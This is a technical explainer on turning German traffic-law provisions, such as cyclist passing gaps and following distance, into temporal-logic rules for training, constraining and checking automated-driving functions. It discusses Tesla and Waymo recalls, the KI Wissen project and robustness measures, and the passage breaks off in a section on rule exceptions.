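# Integrating traffic law into learned driving functions: formal rules in training, control and verification

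## Why learned driving functions need the traffic code

Automated vehicles run on software that developers partly write by hand and partly train on data. The trained parts, called learned functions, detect pedestrians, predict what other road users will do and, in many systems, choose the vehicle's path. Developers usually train them with recordings of driving or scores for simulated driving, not with the traffic code, so the functions obey the law only as far as the recordings or scores happen to favour lawful behaviour. Lawyers and engineers are trying to make the law explicit by rewriting provisions of the code as formalised rules that a computer can evaluate. They use these rules to train the functions, to restrict what the vehicle does on the road and to check how it drove.

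### The parts of a driving system and how they learn

*Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll et al., 2022) divides the driving task into perception, situation interpretation, planning and control. Perception turns the output of cameras, radar and lidar (a laser range sensor) into a list of objects. For example, a pedestrian detector draws a box around each person in the camera image. Situation interpretation, which other writers mostly call prediction, estimates each object's state and what it could do next, such as whether a cyclist will swerve around a parked van. Planning uses both results to choose a route and a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at every point. Control then steers and brakes the vehicle to follow that trajectory.

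Complying with traffic law depends on both perception and prediction. A duty towards cyclists has no effect if the car has not detected the cyclist, and the car must estimate whether a pedestrian wants to cross before it can follow a duty to let them.

One of the two main ways to train a planner is imitation learning, in which the model learns to reproduce recorded driving, usually human. The simplest version minimises the average of ‖π(s) − a‖², where s is a recorded scene, a is what the human driver did in it and π(s) is what the model would do. The best solution by this measure is the average human action in each kind of scene. If drivers on some street pass cyclists at 1.1 m on average, a model that kept 1.5 m would score worse than one that kept 1.1 m. More elaborate models reproduce the whole spread of human behaviour instead of its average, so they also commit violations about as often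 as people do.

In reinforcement learning, the model acts, normally in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for how well it did. Training adjusts the model to increase its total reward. The reward replaces human habits as the standard, and it reflects traffic law only if someone writes the law into it. If a planner only earns points for progress and loses them for collisions, giving a cyclist more room than it takes to avoid contact does not increase its reward.

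### What recorded driving leaves out

Germany's rule on overtaking cyclists shows the difficulty. Section 5(4) of the road traffic regulations (Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung, StVO), as reproduced on the website of Reinfeld, requires a "sufficient" lateral gap to other road users when overtaking. Motor vehicles overtaking pedestrians, cyclists or riders of small electric vehicles must leave at least 1.5 m in built-up areas and at least 2 m outside them. These minimum distances do not apply at junctions if cyclists have passed waiting motor vehicles on the right or stopped beside them.

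This rule is among the easiest in traffic law for a machine to apply, because it mainly compares a measured distance with a number. Grabowski and Wang, in *A Concept to Support AI Models by Using Ontologies*, use the same rule to argue that imitation learning picks up unlawful behaviour, because many drivers do not know the required distance or do not keep it. They give no measurements to support this. Some support comes from a legal opinion published by UDV, the accident research body of the German insurers, before the rule specified a distance. It reports measurements on marked cycle lanes, where drivers often passed with very little room and used the painted line as their guide. In July 2022, two years after the distances were specified, Bavarian ministers joined the cyclists' association ADFC and the motoring club ADAC in a campaign to make drivers aware of the required gap (Bayern, *Herrmann*,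 2022). None of this gives a violation rate, but it makes it unlikely that a model trained on a fleet's recordings would learn to keep 1.5 m.

Grabowski and Wang's conclusion that a model can never learn compliant behaviour from such data seems too strong, because a developer could discard every recorded overtaking manoeuvre that was too close and train on the rest. However, the developer would need a program to decide which manoeuvres were too close, and that program is a formalised rule.

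Changes in the law over time cause a subtler problem. The UDV opinion notes that the StVO gave no specific figure for the passing gap at the time, so it relies on court rulings. The figures took effect on 28 April 2020, according to Bayern's *Novelle der Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung tritt in Kraft* (2020). A pass at 1.3 m in a town therefore broke an explicit limit on that day but not the day before, although the two recordings would look the same. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* that revisions take effect on specific dates and that an automated vehicle has to switch promptly. Duties also differ between countries, and posted limits between cities in the same country. Several provisions can apply to one manoeuvre. Whether a left turn is legal, for example, may depend on the signal, the signs or markings, and the right-of-way rules together. Human drivers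 take a knowledge exam on such rules before they get a licence, but Jian and colleagues observe that the training of driving models has no equivalent.

Some traffic duties also seldom arise. Wörmann and colleagues point out that labelled data for critical scenes is scarce because it is expensive to collect and sometimes unethical to produce. Researchers cannot, for example, stage near-collisions with real pedestrians. Simulation can supply the missing scenes, but someone still has to specify the lawful response to them.

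### Two recalls

Automated vehicles already break traffic law. Jian and colleagues list several cases from a period of about a year: lane and signal violations during Tesla's trial of its driving software in China, a Waymo taxi that stopped illegally and hindered emergency crews, a Baidu robotaxi that stopped inside an intersection, and a fatal crash of a Xiaomi car at a work-zone diversion. They name data-driven training as the main reason automated vehicles often break the law. The two cases with the best public documentation, both from the files of the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), fit that explanation less well than one might expect.

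Tesla's case began as a product feature. On 20 October 2020 the company sent a software release to a limited group of customers who were testing its "Full Self-Driving" Beta, and the release included a function with the name "rolling stop". NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla itself filed, describes how it worked. The car could pass through an all-way-stop intersection at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without first coming to a complete stop, provided that:

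- the driver had enabled the function in the settings;
- the car was approaching an all-way stop;
- it was travelling below 5.6 mph;
- it detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection;
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there;
- visibility was sufficient;
- every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition was not met, the car came to a full stop. Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 and decided on 20 January to recall the 53,822 affected vehicles. It disabled the function with a software update. Tesla knew of no collisions caused by the function.

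Tesla's rolling-stop function was designed to let the car roll through a stop sign when seven conditions held. Learned functions presumably detected the cars and pedestrians, but the violation came from a designed rule that contradicted the law. The case therefore supports legal review of the rules in a driving system, but offers little evidence about training data. A second recall, in February 2023, covered all 362,758 vehicles with the Beta software. Fortune (2023) reports that NHTSA's examples of unsafe behaviour again included incomplete stops, as well as driving straight on from a turn-only lane. Tesla had committed to keeping the rolling-stop function disabled in later releases, so these incomplete stops presumably had another cause.

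US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that shows its stop signals, and to remain stopped. On 22 September 2025, a car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped at a side street beside such a bus in Atlanta, Georgia. It then drove around the front of the bus and down its far side, passing close to children who were getting off. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) describes the incident and records that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

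In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because its cars sometimes drove on when they should have kept waiting for a school bus. Waymo's explanation is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The driving system has features that keep the car from impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. These features had been in place for some time without causing the problem. A software release of 20 August 2025 then changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car that was correctly waiting for a school bus sometimes computed that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road. Between 5 and 17 November Waymo installed an update that gives waiting for the bus precedence over clearing the road. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect and reported no collisions.

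So a change in prediction upset the balance between two reasonable norms in planning. Waymo does not say in the filing which of these parts were learned, so the recall should not be cited as a proven failure of imitation learning. Scarce data is also a doubtful explanation, since Waymo's chief safety officer is quoted in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* as saying that the fleet handles thousands of school bus encounters every week.

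The update did not end the violations. By late January 2026, CBS News had counted at least two dozen in Austin, Texas, at least four of them after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, describes one from 12 January in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles, which the NTSB does not describe as automated, passed the bus during the same stop, so recordings of their driving would have been poor training data. The exchange with the assistant matters more for the design of formal rules, because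 a rule that forbids passing a school bus with active signals works only if the system can establish that there is one.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall remedy works, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents came after November 2025, when Waymo said the update was complete. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* carries Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. It is still unknown why the violations continued after the update. NHTSA is examining that question in its query, and the NTSB has yet to determine a probable cause.

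### KI Wissen

Before either recall, the German project KI Wissen ("AI knowledge") began work on the general problem of building existing knowledge, including traffic regulations, physical laws and social norms, into learned functions for automated driving. The car-parts supplier Continental led the project from January 2021 to December 2023, with funding from the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Climate Action. The project presented its results in Frankfurt in March 2024.

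Published figures on the size of KI Wissen differ. Continental's *‘KI Wissen’ Ends With Final Event in Frankfurt* (2024) gives a budget of more than 25 million euros, and Automotive Agentur's *Projektsteckbrief Autonomes Fahren* gives funding of 17.4 million. The smaller figure is most likely the public grant, and the larger one the total cost, including the partners' own contributions. Continental counts 15 partners. The Automotive Agentur profile also lists 15, counting two Fraunhofer institutes separately; they include Bosch, Valeo and the Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt). Fraunhofer FOKUS's *KI-Wissen* gives 16.

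The consortium divided the research into three tasks, with a fourth sub-project to try out the results in three use cases.

Knowledge integration means building knowledge into the model, mainly during training. One way is to add a penalty to the training objective for outputs that contradict a known rule. The knowledge can also be about road infrastructure rather than conduct. Grabowski and Wang, of BASt and Fraunhofer FOKUS, turned the German technical specifications for lane markings into an ontology, a machine-readable network of concepts and their relations. The ontology includes, for instance, the fact that stop lines occur at junctions and never on motorways. Such facts can help a vehicle identify a marking when accurate sensor data is missing.

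Knowledge extraction, by contrast, derives something a person can read from a trained model, such as a set of rules that approximates its decisions or a map of the image regions that led to a detection. Knowledge conformity compares the model's behaviour with the formalised knowledge. Continental describes the goal as a plausibility check that detects non-conforming decisions by a driving function, for use in training and in making the finished function safer.

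Fraunhofer FOKUS was responsible for making the traffic regulations usable for AI components, and considers the approval of autonomous vehicles inconceivable unless they comply with the law. It also pointed out early on that a deer on the road may justify crossing a solid centre line, so a system that treats every rule as absolute will sometimes behave worse than a sensible driver. Continental reports 17 patent filings, 13 of them its own. The research institute fortiss, another partner, claims in its *Case study KI Wissen* that the combined methods significantly improve safety and data efficiency. Neither gives a figure for how much a vehicle's compliance with traffic law improved.

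### From statute to road

Experts and engineers have to define a provision in measurable terms and turn it into a formula before it can affect a vehicle. The StVO gives a number for the gap when overtaking cyclists, but someone still has to decide between which points of the car and bicycle to measure it and when overtaking begins. For other road users, the same paragraph requires only a "sufficient" gap, so an expert has to replace the word with a measurable condition, a step called concretisation. Engineers then define predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about the scene such as "the car is overtaking a cyclist" or "the road is in a built-up area", and combine them into a formula. The junction exception needs its own predicates, including one for whether the cyclist came up on the right while the car was waiting. The formula also needs a rank relative to other rules for situations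 where the car cannot obey them all.

A reviewer with the authority to do so should accept the resulting formula for a stated jurisdiction, date and use before anyone relies on it. Tesla's seven conditions show what can reach the road when that review fails or never takes place. An approved rule can then serve in training as a penalty, a reward or a filter on the data. In the vehicle, it can be used in a shield, which blocks or replaces planned actions that would break the rule, and in a monitor, which evaluates the rule on planned or driven trajectories and reports violations. Both depend on perception to evaluate the predicates correctly. When the legislature changes the paragraph, as it did in April 2020, reviewers need to recheck the formula, its approval and every model trained with it.

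## Turning a legal provision into a formula

Section 4(1) of the *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2013) requires drivers to keep a gap that, as a rule, lets them stop behind the vehicle ahead even if it brakes suddenly. A computer cannot evaluate this sentence as it stands because it gives no distance, does not specify how quickly the driver reacts or how hard each vehicle brakes, and allows exceptions ("as a rule") without listing them. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) turns this rule and eight others for German motorways into formulas. It divides the work into four steps, with most of the legal decisions in the second.

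### From section 4(1) to temporal logic

The first step is to extract the duty from its legal sources. For the following distance, these are section 4(1) and a parallel article of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty that many countries use as the basis of their own codes. For other duties, Maierhofer and colleagues add court decisions, a legal commentary and advice from lawyers. The Convention alone would not be enough because it is less concrete than national law. One paragraph can contain several duties. For example, the second sentence of section 4(1) forbids the driver in front from braking hard without a compelling reason, and this becomes a separate rule.

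They then concretise the rule in ordinary language so that lawyers can check the result. In their version, the car must stay far enough behind the vehicles ahead in its lane to avoid a collision even if one or several of them suddenly stop. If another vehicle cuts in and leaves too small a gap, they give the car three seconds to restore a safe distance. Section 4(1) does not mention vehicles cutting in, but they replace its open-ended "as a rule" with this single, time-limited exception.

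The third step is to find the predicates in this sentence and define each one in terms of positions, speeds and lane geometry. For example, one vehicle is in front of another if its rear bumper is further along the road than the other's front bumper. A vehicle is cutting in if it occupies more than one lane, overlaps the car's lane and is heading towards it. Engineers can reuse these predicates in other rules.

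Finally, they combine the predicates into a formula. With shortened names and the three seconds filled in, it reads:

G( same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s]( cut_in ∧ P ¬cut_in ) ⇒ safe_distance )

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "if … then". The letters are temporal operators. G ("globally") requires the expression in brackets to hold at every moment until the end of the recording. P ("previously") refers to the previous moment, so "cut_in ∧ P ¬cut_in" is true only at the instant when another vehicle starts to cut in. O ("once") with the interval [0, 3 s] is true if that instant was within the last three seconds. For three seconds after a cut-in starts, the "if" part of the rule is therefore false, and the car may be too close without breaking the rule. Other rules need F ("eventually"), which requires something to happen later, or S ("since"), which requires one condition to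 have held since another did.

A program can now evaluate the formula on any trajectory, whether a person, a conventional planner or a learned function produced it. The program evaluates the formula once for each other vehicle within sensor range.

### Measuring the gap to a cyclist

Engineers can choose between several temporal logics. The best known, linear temporal logic (LTL), can express the order of events but not how long they last, as Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022) point out in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. LTL therefore cannot directly express the three seconds above. Both Munich papers use metric temporal logic (MTL), which adds time intervals. Their predicates are either true or false at each moment, and so is the result.

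A planner often needs to know more than that. If it has to improve an unlawful trajectory, or choose the less bad of two, it needs to know by how much each one breaks the rule. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, consider LTL less suitable for planning for this reason. Signal temporal logic (STL) solves the problem by writing each predicate as a measured quantity that must not be negative. For the rule "always, if overtaking a cyclist, the lateral gap is at least 1.5 m", the formula is:

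G( overtaking_cyclist ⇒ gap − 1.5 m ≥ 0 )

The robustness of a formula is a number that engineers compute from the inside out. Halder, Homburger and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Planning with Signal Temporal Logic Costs using Deterministic Path Integral Optimization*, give the standard definition:

- the robustness of a predicate "b ≥ 0" is the value of b;
- "not" reverses the sign;
- "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" the larger;
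- G takes the smallest value over its time interval, and F the largest.

Suppose a car in a town measures the gap three times while passing a cyclist and gets 1.8 m, 1.4 m and 1.6 m. Subtracting the required 1.5 m gives +0.3, −0.1 and +0.1 m. G takes the smallest of these, so the robustness of the manoeuvre is −0.1 m. The car broke the rule, coming 10 cm too close at worst. Checking only the average gap, which was 1.6 m, would have missed the violation.

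The "if" part of the formula also has a robustness. "If a then b" is equivalent to "not a, or b", so its robustness is the larger of −ρ(a) and ρ(b), where ρ stands for robustness. If overtaking is either true or false, engineers can give it a robustness of +∞ when true and −∞ when false. While the car is overtaking, −ρ(a) is −∞, so the result is the robustness of the gap requirement. At all other times the result is +∞, so those moments don't affect the minimum.

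An engineer might instead define overtaking by how many metres the car overlaps the bicycle lengthwise. The robustness value would then understate the missing distance at the start and end of the manoeuvre, when the overlap is small. With an overlap of 5 cm and a gap of 1.4 m, the robustness is the larger of −0.05 and −0.1, which is −0.05. The negative sign still indicates a violation, but the value now measures the overlap instead of the missing distance. Two engineers can therefore agree on whether the rule is violated in every case and still compute different degrees of violation.

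Standard robustness also does not account for duration. A car that stays at 1.4 m for the whole manoeuvre gets the same −0.1 m as one that comes that close for an instant. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues list many alternatives, including averages, accumulated violations and measures of time, and propose their own, which combines space and time. Section 5(4) only sets a 1.5 m threshold, so it provides no basis for choosing among them. The choice matters more once developers use robustness as a training loss, because the model then learns to reduce whichever quantity they picked.

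The formula for the complete provision is longer because it must also cover the 2 m minimum outside built-up areas and the exception at junctions. The exception depends on what the cyclist did while the car was waiting, so the formula needs an operator that refers to the past, such as O. The exception suspends only the sentence that contains the figures. The preceding sentence still requires a "sufficient" gap, so where the exception applies, the engineer has to find another number for this vague term.

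### Several distances from one sentence

In the formula for section 4(1), the predicate "safe_distance" contains the most consequential choice. Maierhofer and colleagues define it with a stopping-distance calculation taken from earlier work. In slightly simpler notation, the required gap is:

d = v₂·t + v₂²/(2b₂) − v₁²/(2b₁)

Here v₁ and b₁ are the speed and braking deceleration of the vehicle in front, v₂ and b₂ are those of the following vehicle, and t is the following driver's reaction time. The first two terms give the distance the following vehicle covers before it stops, and the third gives the distance the vehicle in front covers while braking. The gap must be at least the difference between these distances. If both vehicles travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the two braking terms cancel, and only the distance covered during the reaction time remains. At 100 km/h, or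 27.8 m/s, a reaction time of one second gives a gap of 27.8 m.

German drivers also know the rule of thumb that the following distance in metres should be half the speedometer reading, which gives 50 m at 100 km/h. The table shows how much the results differ. The braking values in the third row are illustrative, and the last row uses the values from the 2020 paper.

| Method | Assumptions | Gap at 100 km/h |
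|---|---|---|
| Half the speedometer | none | 50 m |
| Stopping distance | reaction time 1 s, equal braking | 27.8 m |
| Stopping distance, weaker brakes behind | reaction time 1 s, front vehicle 8 m/s², following vehicle 6 m/s² | 43.9 m |
| Stopping distance, values of Maierhofer and colleagues | reaction time 0.3 s, front vehicle 10.5 m/s², following vehicle 10 m/s² | 10.2 m |

For ordinary cars and other vehicles without a special rule, the StVO requires a following distance that allows them to stop, but gives no figure in metres. According to the Bundesministerium der Justiz text, the half-speedometer distance is mandatory only for motor vehicles that may drive on ice or snow without winter tyres. These vehicles may not exceed 50 km/h, so the required distance is at most 25 m at a lawful speed. Section 4(3) sets a fixed minimum of 50 m, but only for buses and lorries over 3.5 t travelling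 above 50 km/h on motorways.

The stopping-distance formula follows that wording more closely and, unlike the rule of thumb, accounts for a difference in speed between the two cars. With the values from the 2020 paper, a car at 120 km/h behind one at 100 km/h needs a gap of 28.8 m, almost three times the gap needed when both drive at 100 km/h. Under the rule of thumb, half the speedometer reading, the gap rises only from 50 m to 60 m. But the rule of thumb leaves a margin for worn tyres and inattention, and a police officer can check it without knowing anything about the cars' brakes. Both are defensible readings of section 4(1), and a car programmed with one would often violate the other. Choosing between them is therefore a legal decision, even though it appears in the code as a few parameters.

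A reaction time of 0.3 s may be reasonable for an automated vehicle. Maierhofer and colleagues argue that such vehicles can keep a safe distance without disturbing the traffic flow because they react faster than people do. However, they used the same value to judge human drivers. They applied eight of their rules to more than 2,500 vehicles in highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, and found that 62.92% kept the safe distance, 77.92% kept to the speed limit and only 36.56% obeyed all eight rules. A reaction time of one second is more realistic for a person and adds 19 m to the required gap at 100 km/h, so the share of drivers who kept a lawful distance was probably lower than 62.92%. Even with the 0.3 s value, more than a third of the vehicles followed too closely, which supports the concern that a model trained to imitate them would learn to do the same.

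### Where the thresholds come from

Most vague terms in the StVO need a threshold of this kind. The 2020 paper contains about two dozen parameters and labels them all as user-defined. Some of them replace a specific legal phrase:

| Provision | Duty or permission in the StVO | Threshold in the 2020 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Section 3(2) | Not driving so slowly that traffic flow suffers, unless there is a good reason | Less than 54 km/h below the permitted or suggested speed |
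| Section 4(1) | Not braking hard without a compelling reason | At most 2 m/s² if no vehicle is ahead |
| Section 7(2a) | Passing a slow queue on the right at slightly higher speed | Less than 20 km/h faster |
| Section 11(2) | Forming an emergency lane once traffic moves at walking speed or stands still | At least three vehicles ahead in the lane at 30 km/h or less |

Two of these thresholds differ noticeably from the law. Section 11(2) requires cars to make room for emergency vehicles when traffic slows to walking speed, whereas the formula already requires it at 30 km/h. This does little harm, but the braking rule is more worrying. Its limit of 2 m/s² is a fifth of the full braking assumed in the same paper, and only other vehicles count as a reason to brake harder. On an otherwise empty motorway, a car that brakes at 3 m/s² for a deer violates the formula, although the deer is surely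 a compelling reason. A planner trained or constrained with this rule would have an incentive to brake too gently.

Courts can supply both the conditions of a rule and its numbers. The intersection paper from 2022 uses them mainly for the conditions. Its traffic-light rule forbids a car to cross on yellow if it could have stopped before the intersection without braking too hard. Maierhofer and colleagues cite four court decisions for the rule as a whole, two from the Federal Court of Justice, but the threshold for braking too hard, 4 m/s², is again a user-defined parameter. The thresholds in the rule on giving way are also user-defined, although the rule is based on the StVO, a commentary and a decision of the higher regional court in Schleswig. The StVO forbids drivers to endanger or substantially hinder anyone who has priority. In the formula, a car does so if, for instance, the vehicle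 with priority is within 15 m behind it and has to brake at 1 m/s² or more, or if the car enters the area where their paths cross less than half a second after the other vehicle has left.

The figure for the gap to cyclists came from the courts. *Neue Spielregeln* (ADFC Radwelt, 2020) reports that the 2020 amendment wrote standards into the StVO that judges had developed for the "sufficient" gap. However, Section 5(4) does not specify where to start measuring, although the case law had addressed this. The Polizei Sachsen leaflet *Halten Sie ausreichend Seitenabstand!* quotes a 2003 decision of the higher regional court in Düsseldorf that required 1.5 m in addition to the space in which a cyclist sways, which the leaflet puts at no less than 1 m.

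This changes the worked example if the car measured its three gaps from the handlebar. If the handlebar is 0.6 m wide and the bicycle is in the middle of a space 1 m wide, the space extends 0.2 m beyond the handlebar on each side. By the Düsseldorf standard, the three values then become +0.1, −0.3 and −0.1, and the robustness falls from −0.1 m to −0.3 m. An older Austrian standard leads to the opposite verdict. The Austrian supreme court (OGH, 1961) found 70 cm sufficient for overtaking a cyclist at low speed. With that threshold, the same manoeuvre has a robustness of +0.7 m, provided the car was slow. Austria has since adopted the same two minimums as Germany, according to the current provision on JUSLINE, a website for Austrian law.

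Thresholds can also come from recorded driving. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues note that engineers either have experts write temporal logic specifications or derive them from data. Deriving them from data is risky for traffic law. If someone adjusted the required following distance until most drivers in highD complied, the formula would describe how people drive, and a model trained with it would have the same faults as one trained directly on the recordings.

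Both Munich papers use recordings only to test finished rules. Such tests can show that a formula is far too strict, but a high compliance rate does not prove that it is right. An "if … then" rule is satisfied whenever its "if" part is false. All vehicles in highD complied with the emergency-lane rule because the recordings contained no traffic jam. At two intersections from inD, a similar set of drone recordings, about 90% of vehicles complied with the stop-sign rule, although most of them never passed the stop sign. The rate must have been much lower among those that did. Many drivers rolled slowly over the line, as Tesla's cars did before the recall, and others stopped on it or just behind it.

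The rule also requires the car to stand still for three seconds within a metre of the stop line. A driver who stops completely 1.5 m before the line, looks and drives on violates the formula. The description of the stop sign quoted in the paper only requires drivers to stop and give way, and it specifies no duration. A lawyer reviewing the rule would have to decide whether the three seconds and the one metre are acceptable.

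### Duties, positions and proofs

Temporal logic describes what happens in a trajectory but has no symbol for "must" or "may". Deontic logic, the logic of obligations and permissions, has symbols for both. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) reports that early work used deontic logic to represent traffic laws as obligations that a driver may sometimes violate with justification. If the gap is 1.4 m, a temporal formula requiring 1.5 m becomes false, but the deontic statement "the car is obliged to keep 1.5 m" remains true. Further conclusions can then be drawn from the violation, such as a duty to move away.

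The difference is clearest for permissions. Section 7(2a) of the StVO allows drivers to pass a slow queue on the right. Maierhofer and colleagues express this as one of several alternatives in their rule against driving faster than traffic to the left. This is adequate for judging whether a manoeuvre was lawful, but it does not distinguish conduct that the law expressly permits from conduct that it does not mention. Section 11(3) depends on that distinction because it obliges drivers who would otherwise be allowed to proceed to give up that right if the traffic situation requires it. Deontic logic can state the permission and the duty separately, which also helps with exceptions and priorities between rules.

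Some researchers have built positions into the logic itself. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) criticises earlier formalisations for leaving out the spatial aspects of traffic rules. In the Munich papers, for instance, a relation such as "in front of" is hidden inside a predicate. In *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications*, Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues (2026) divide a motorway into a grid and add operators that look one cell to the front, back, left or right. They also name vehicles and can store a past position under a name, so a formula can refer to where a particular car was one step ago. A program can search the grid efficiently, but the grid is too coarse for the cyclist rule, because gaps of 1.4 m and 1.5 m would normally fall into the same cell. The logic is more useful for testing the order of moves in an overtaking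 manoeuvre.

*Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) adds timed automata, which are state-transition diagrams with clocks. The plan is to run the automata of several rules in parallel to find possible conflicts before a vehicle encounters them on the road.

Theorem proving addresses a different weakness, the mistakes people make when they write formulas and programs. In the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, a person writes definitions and proofs in a formal language, and the software checks every step. *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* (Rizaldi and Althoff, 2015) uses it to formalise a subset of the Vienna Convention's rules for highways. The paper treats these rules as requirements and argues that a vehicle proven always to satisfy them cannot be held responsible for a collision.

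That argument seems too optimistic, at least under German law. Section 1 of the StVO also requires constant caution and mutual consideration, and it forbids drivers from endangering others. A proof that covers only some of the specific rules does not show that a vehicle meets this general duty.

Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) applied the method to German overtaking rules in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*. The team, which included two lawyers from the University of Würzburg, wrote the rules in LTL and used Isabelle to precisely define vague concepts such as "maintaining safe distance". They then proved that their monitor gives the answer that the formal rule prescribes. This rules out errors such as a program handling two vehicles correctly but failing with three.

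The proof starts from the formal rule, so it cannot show that the rule matches the statute. If someone had entered 1.0 m as the gap to cyclists, the Isabelle proof would still have succeeded, showing that the monitor enforces 1.0 m, and only a person who knows the law could have found the error.

Isabelle can nevertheless help expose a definition that does not mean what its author intended. The 2020 motorway paper appears to contain one. It defines unnecessary braking by the condition that if the car is decelerating, then it is decelerating harder than the situation allows. Read literally, this condition also holds for every car that is not decelerating, because the "if" part is false, so almost every vehicle would be braking unnecessarily. The paper reports that 94.93% of vehicles complied with the rule, so the program presumably used "and" where the printed definition has "if … then". Anyone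 trying to prove in Isabelle that a car at constant speed never brakes unnecessarily would have found the error when the proof failed.

### How much of the code is covered

Published formalisations cover only a small part of any traffic code. Rizaldi and colleagues formalised three overtaking rules, according to the 2021 paper on spatial logic for junctions. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll noted in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) that no one had yet provided a consistent set of rules for even one type of driving environment. Esterle and colleagues then published such a set in LTL for dual carriageways and tested it on a public dataset.

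The two Munich papers add nine rules for motorways and five for intersections. The motorway rules cover the safe distance, unnecessary braking, speed limits, traffic flow, stopping, passing on the right, turning and reversing, the emergency lane, and making room for vehicles joining from a ramp. They assume structurally separated carriageways without intersections. *Robust Traffic Rules and Knowledge Representation for Conflict Resolution in Autonomous Driving* lists the lack of intersections among the main limits of this early work.

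Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff closed part of that gap in 2022 with rules for stop signs, traffic lights, right before left, priority signs and left turns. They reduce the many signs and provisions on right of way to a comparison of numbers. Each sign gets a value for each direction of travel. The value is 4 or 5 on a priority road, 3 on a road without signs, 2 at a give-way sign and 1 at a stop sign. The vehicle with the higher value goes first, and if the values are equal, the vehicle from the right does. If an additional sign shows that the priority road bends, a driver who follows the bend gets a 5 and one who goes straight on gets a 4.

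Recorded traffic did not contain every situation, so the rules were also tested on simulated and hand-made scenes. In the simulations with traffic lights, about 18% of the vehicles violated the traffic-light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late.

The intersection rules exclude pedestrians, cyclists, crossings, buses, trams, congestion and signals from police officers. They also assume that the car has an unobstructed view. These are considerable omissions for city driving. Neither paper includes a rule for the gap to cyclists, although it is easy to formalise.

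Together, the 14 rules cite provisions from 13 sections of the StVO, often only one paragraph of each, while the official text with its annexes runs to 82 pages. The rules matter more in practice than this count suggests. Mistakes over priority caused 17.6% of car accidents in Germany in 2019, too short a distance 16.1% and inappropriate speed 10.8%, according to statistics quoted in the intersection paper. The published rules address all three causes, at least between motor vehicles and under the stated assumptions.

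Covering more rules takes a lot of manual work, since each new rule requires reading the case law, setting thresholds that a lawyer can accept and testing the formula in scenes where the rule applies. Manas and colleagues call encoding a complete traffic code arduous and observe that researchers often start with a subset, such as motorway driving or basic intersections. This work is one reason for the recent interest in having language models draft the formulas.

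## Exceptions and conflicts between rules

A car has broken down on a two-lane road with a solid centre line, and the lane is too narrow for other vehicles to pass without crossing the line. Many human drivers would check that the oncoming lane is clear, cross the line and drive on. An automated vehicle that must satisfy the formula G(¬crossing_solid_line) has to wait until the car is moved, even if it detects that the other lane is empty, because the formula has no exceptions.

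Morignot and Nashashibi (2012) discussed the same case, a defective car beside a continuous line. They wanted to keep automated vehicles from getting stuck in such situations, where the regulations are probably too restrictive. Researchers have since tried several ways of letting the vehicle pass, which differ mainly in where they put the exception.

### An exception inside the formula

The simplest way is to extend the formula. Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, add exceptions to a base rule with "or". In their work, which KI Wissen partly funded, an exception means that a rule does not apply or that another rule overrides it, whereas a violation means that a driver breaks a rule that does apply. Manas and colleagues later illustrated the method with the solid line, which a car may cross to get past a stalled vehicle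 "if done with caution". As a formula, this could read:

G( ¬crossing_solid_line ∨ ( passing_stalled_vehicle ∧ oncoming_lane_clear ) )

At every moment, the car must either stay on its side of the line or be passing a stalled vehicle while the oncoming lane is clear. The predicate for passing must stay true until the car is back in its lane, or the car will violate the formula halfway through the manoeuvre. The predicate for a clear lane replaces "with caution" and must specify a distance. If the car needs 40 m to pass at 30 km/h, passing takes 4.8 seconds, and an oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 67 m in that time. The lane must therefore be clear for at least 107 m, before any safety margin is added.

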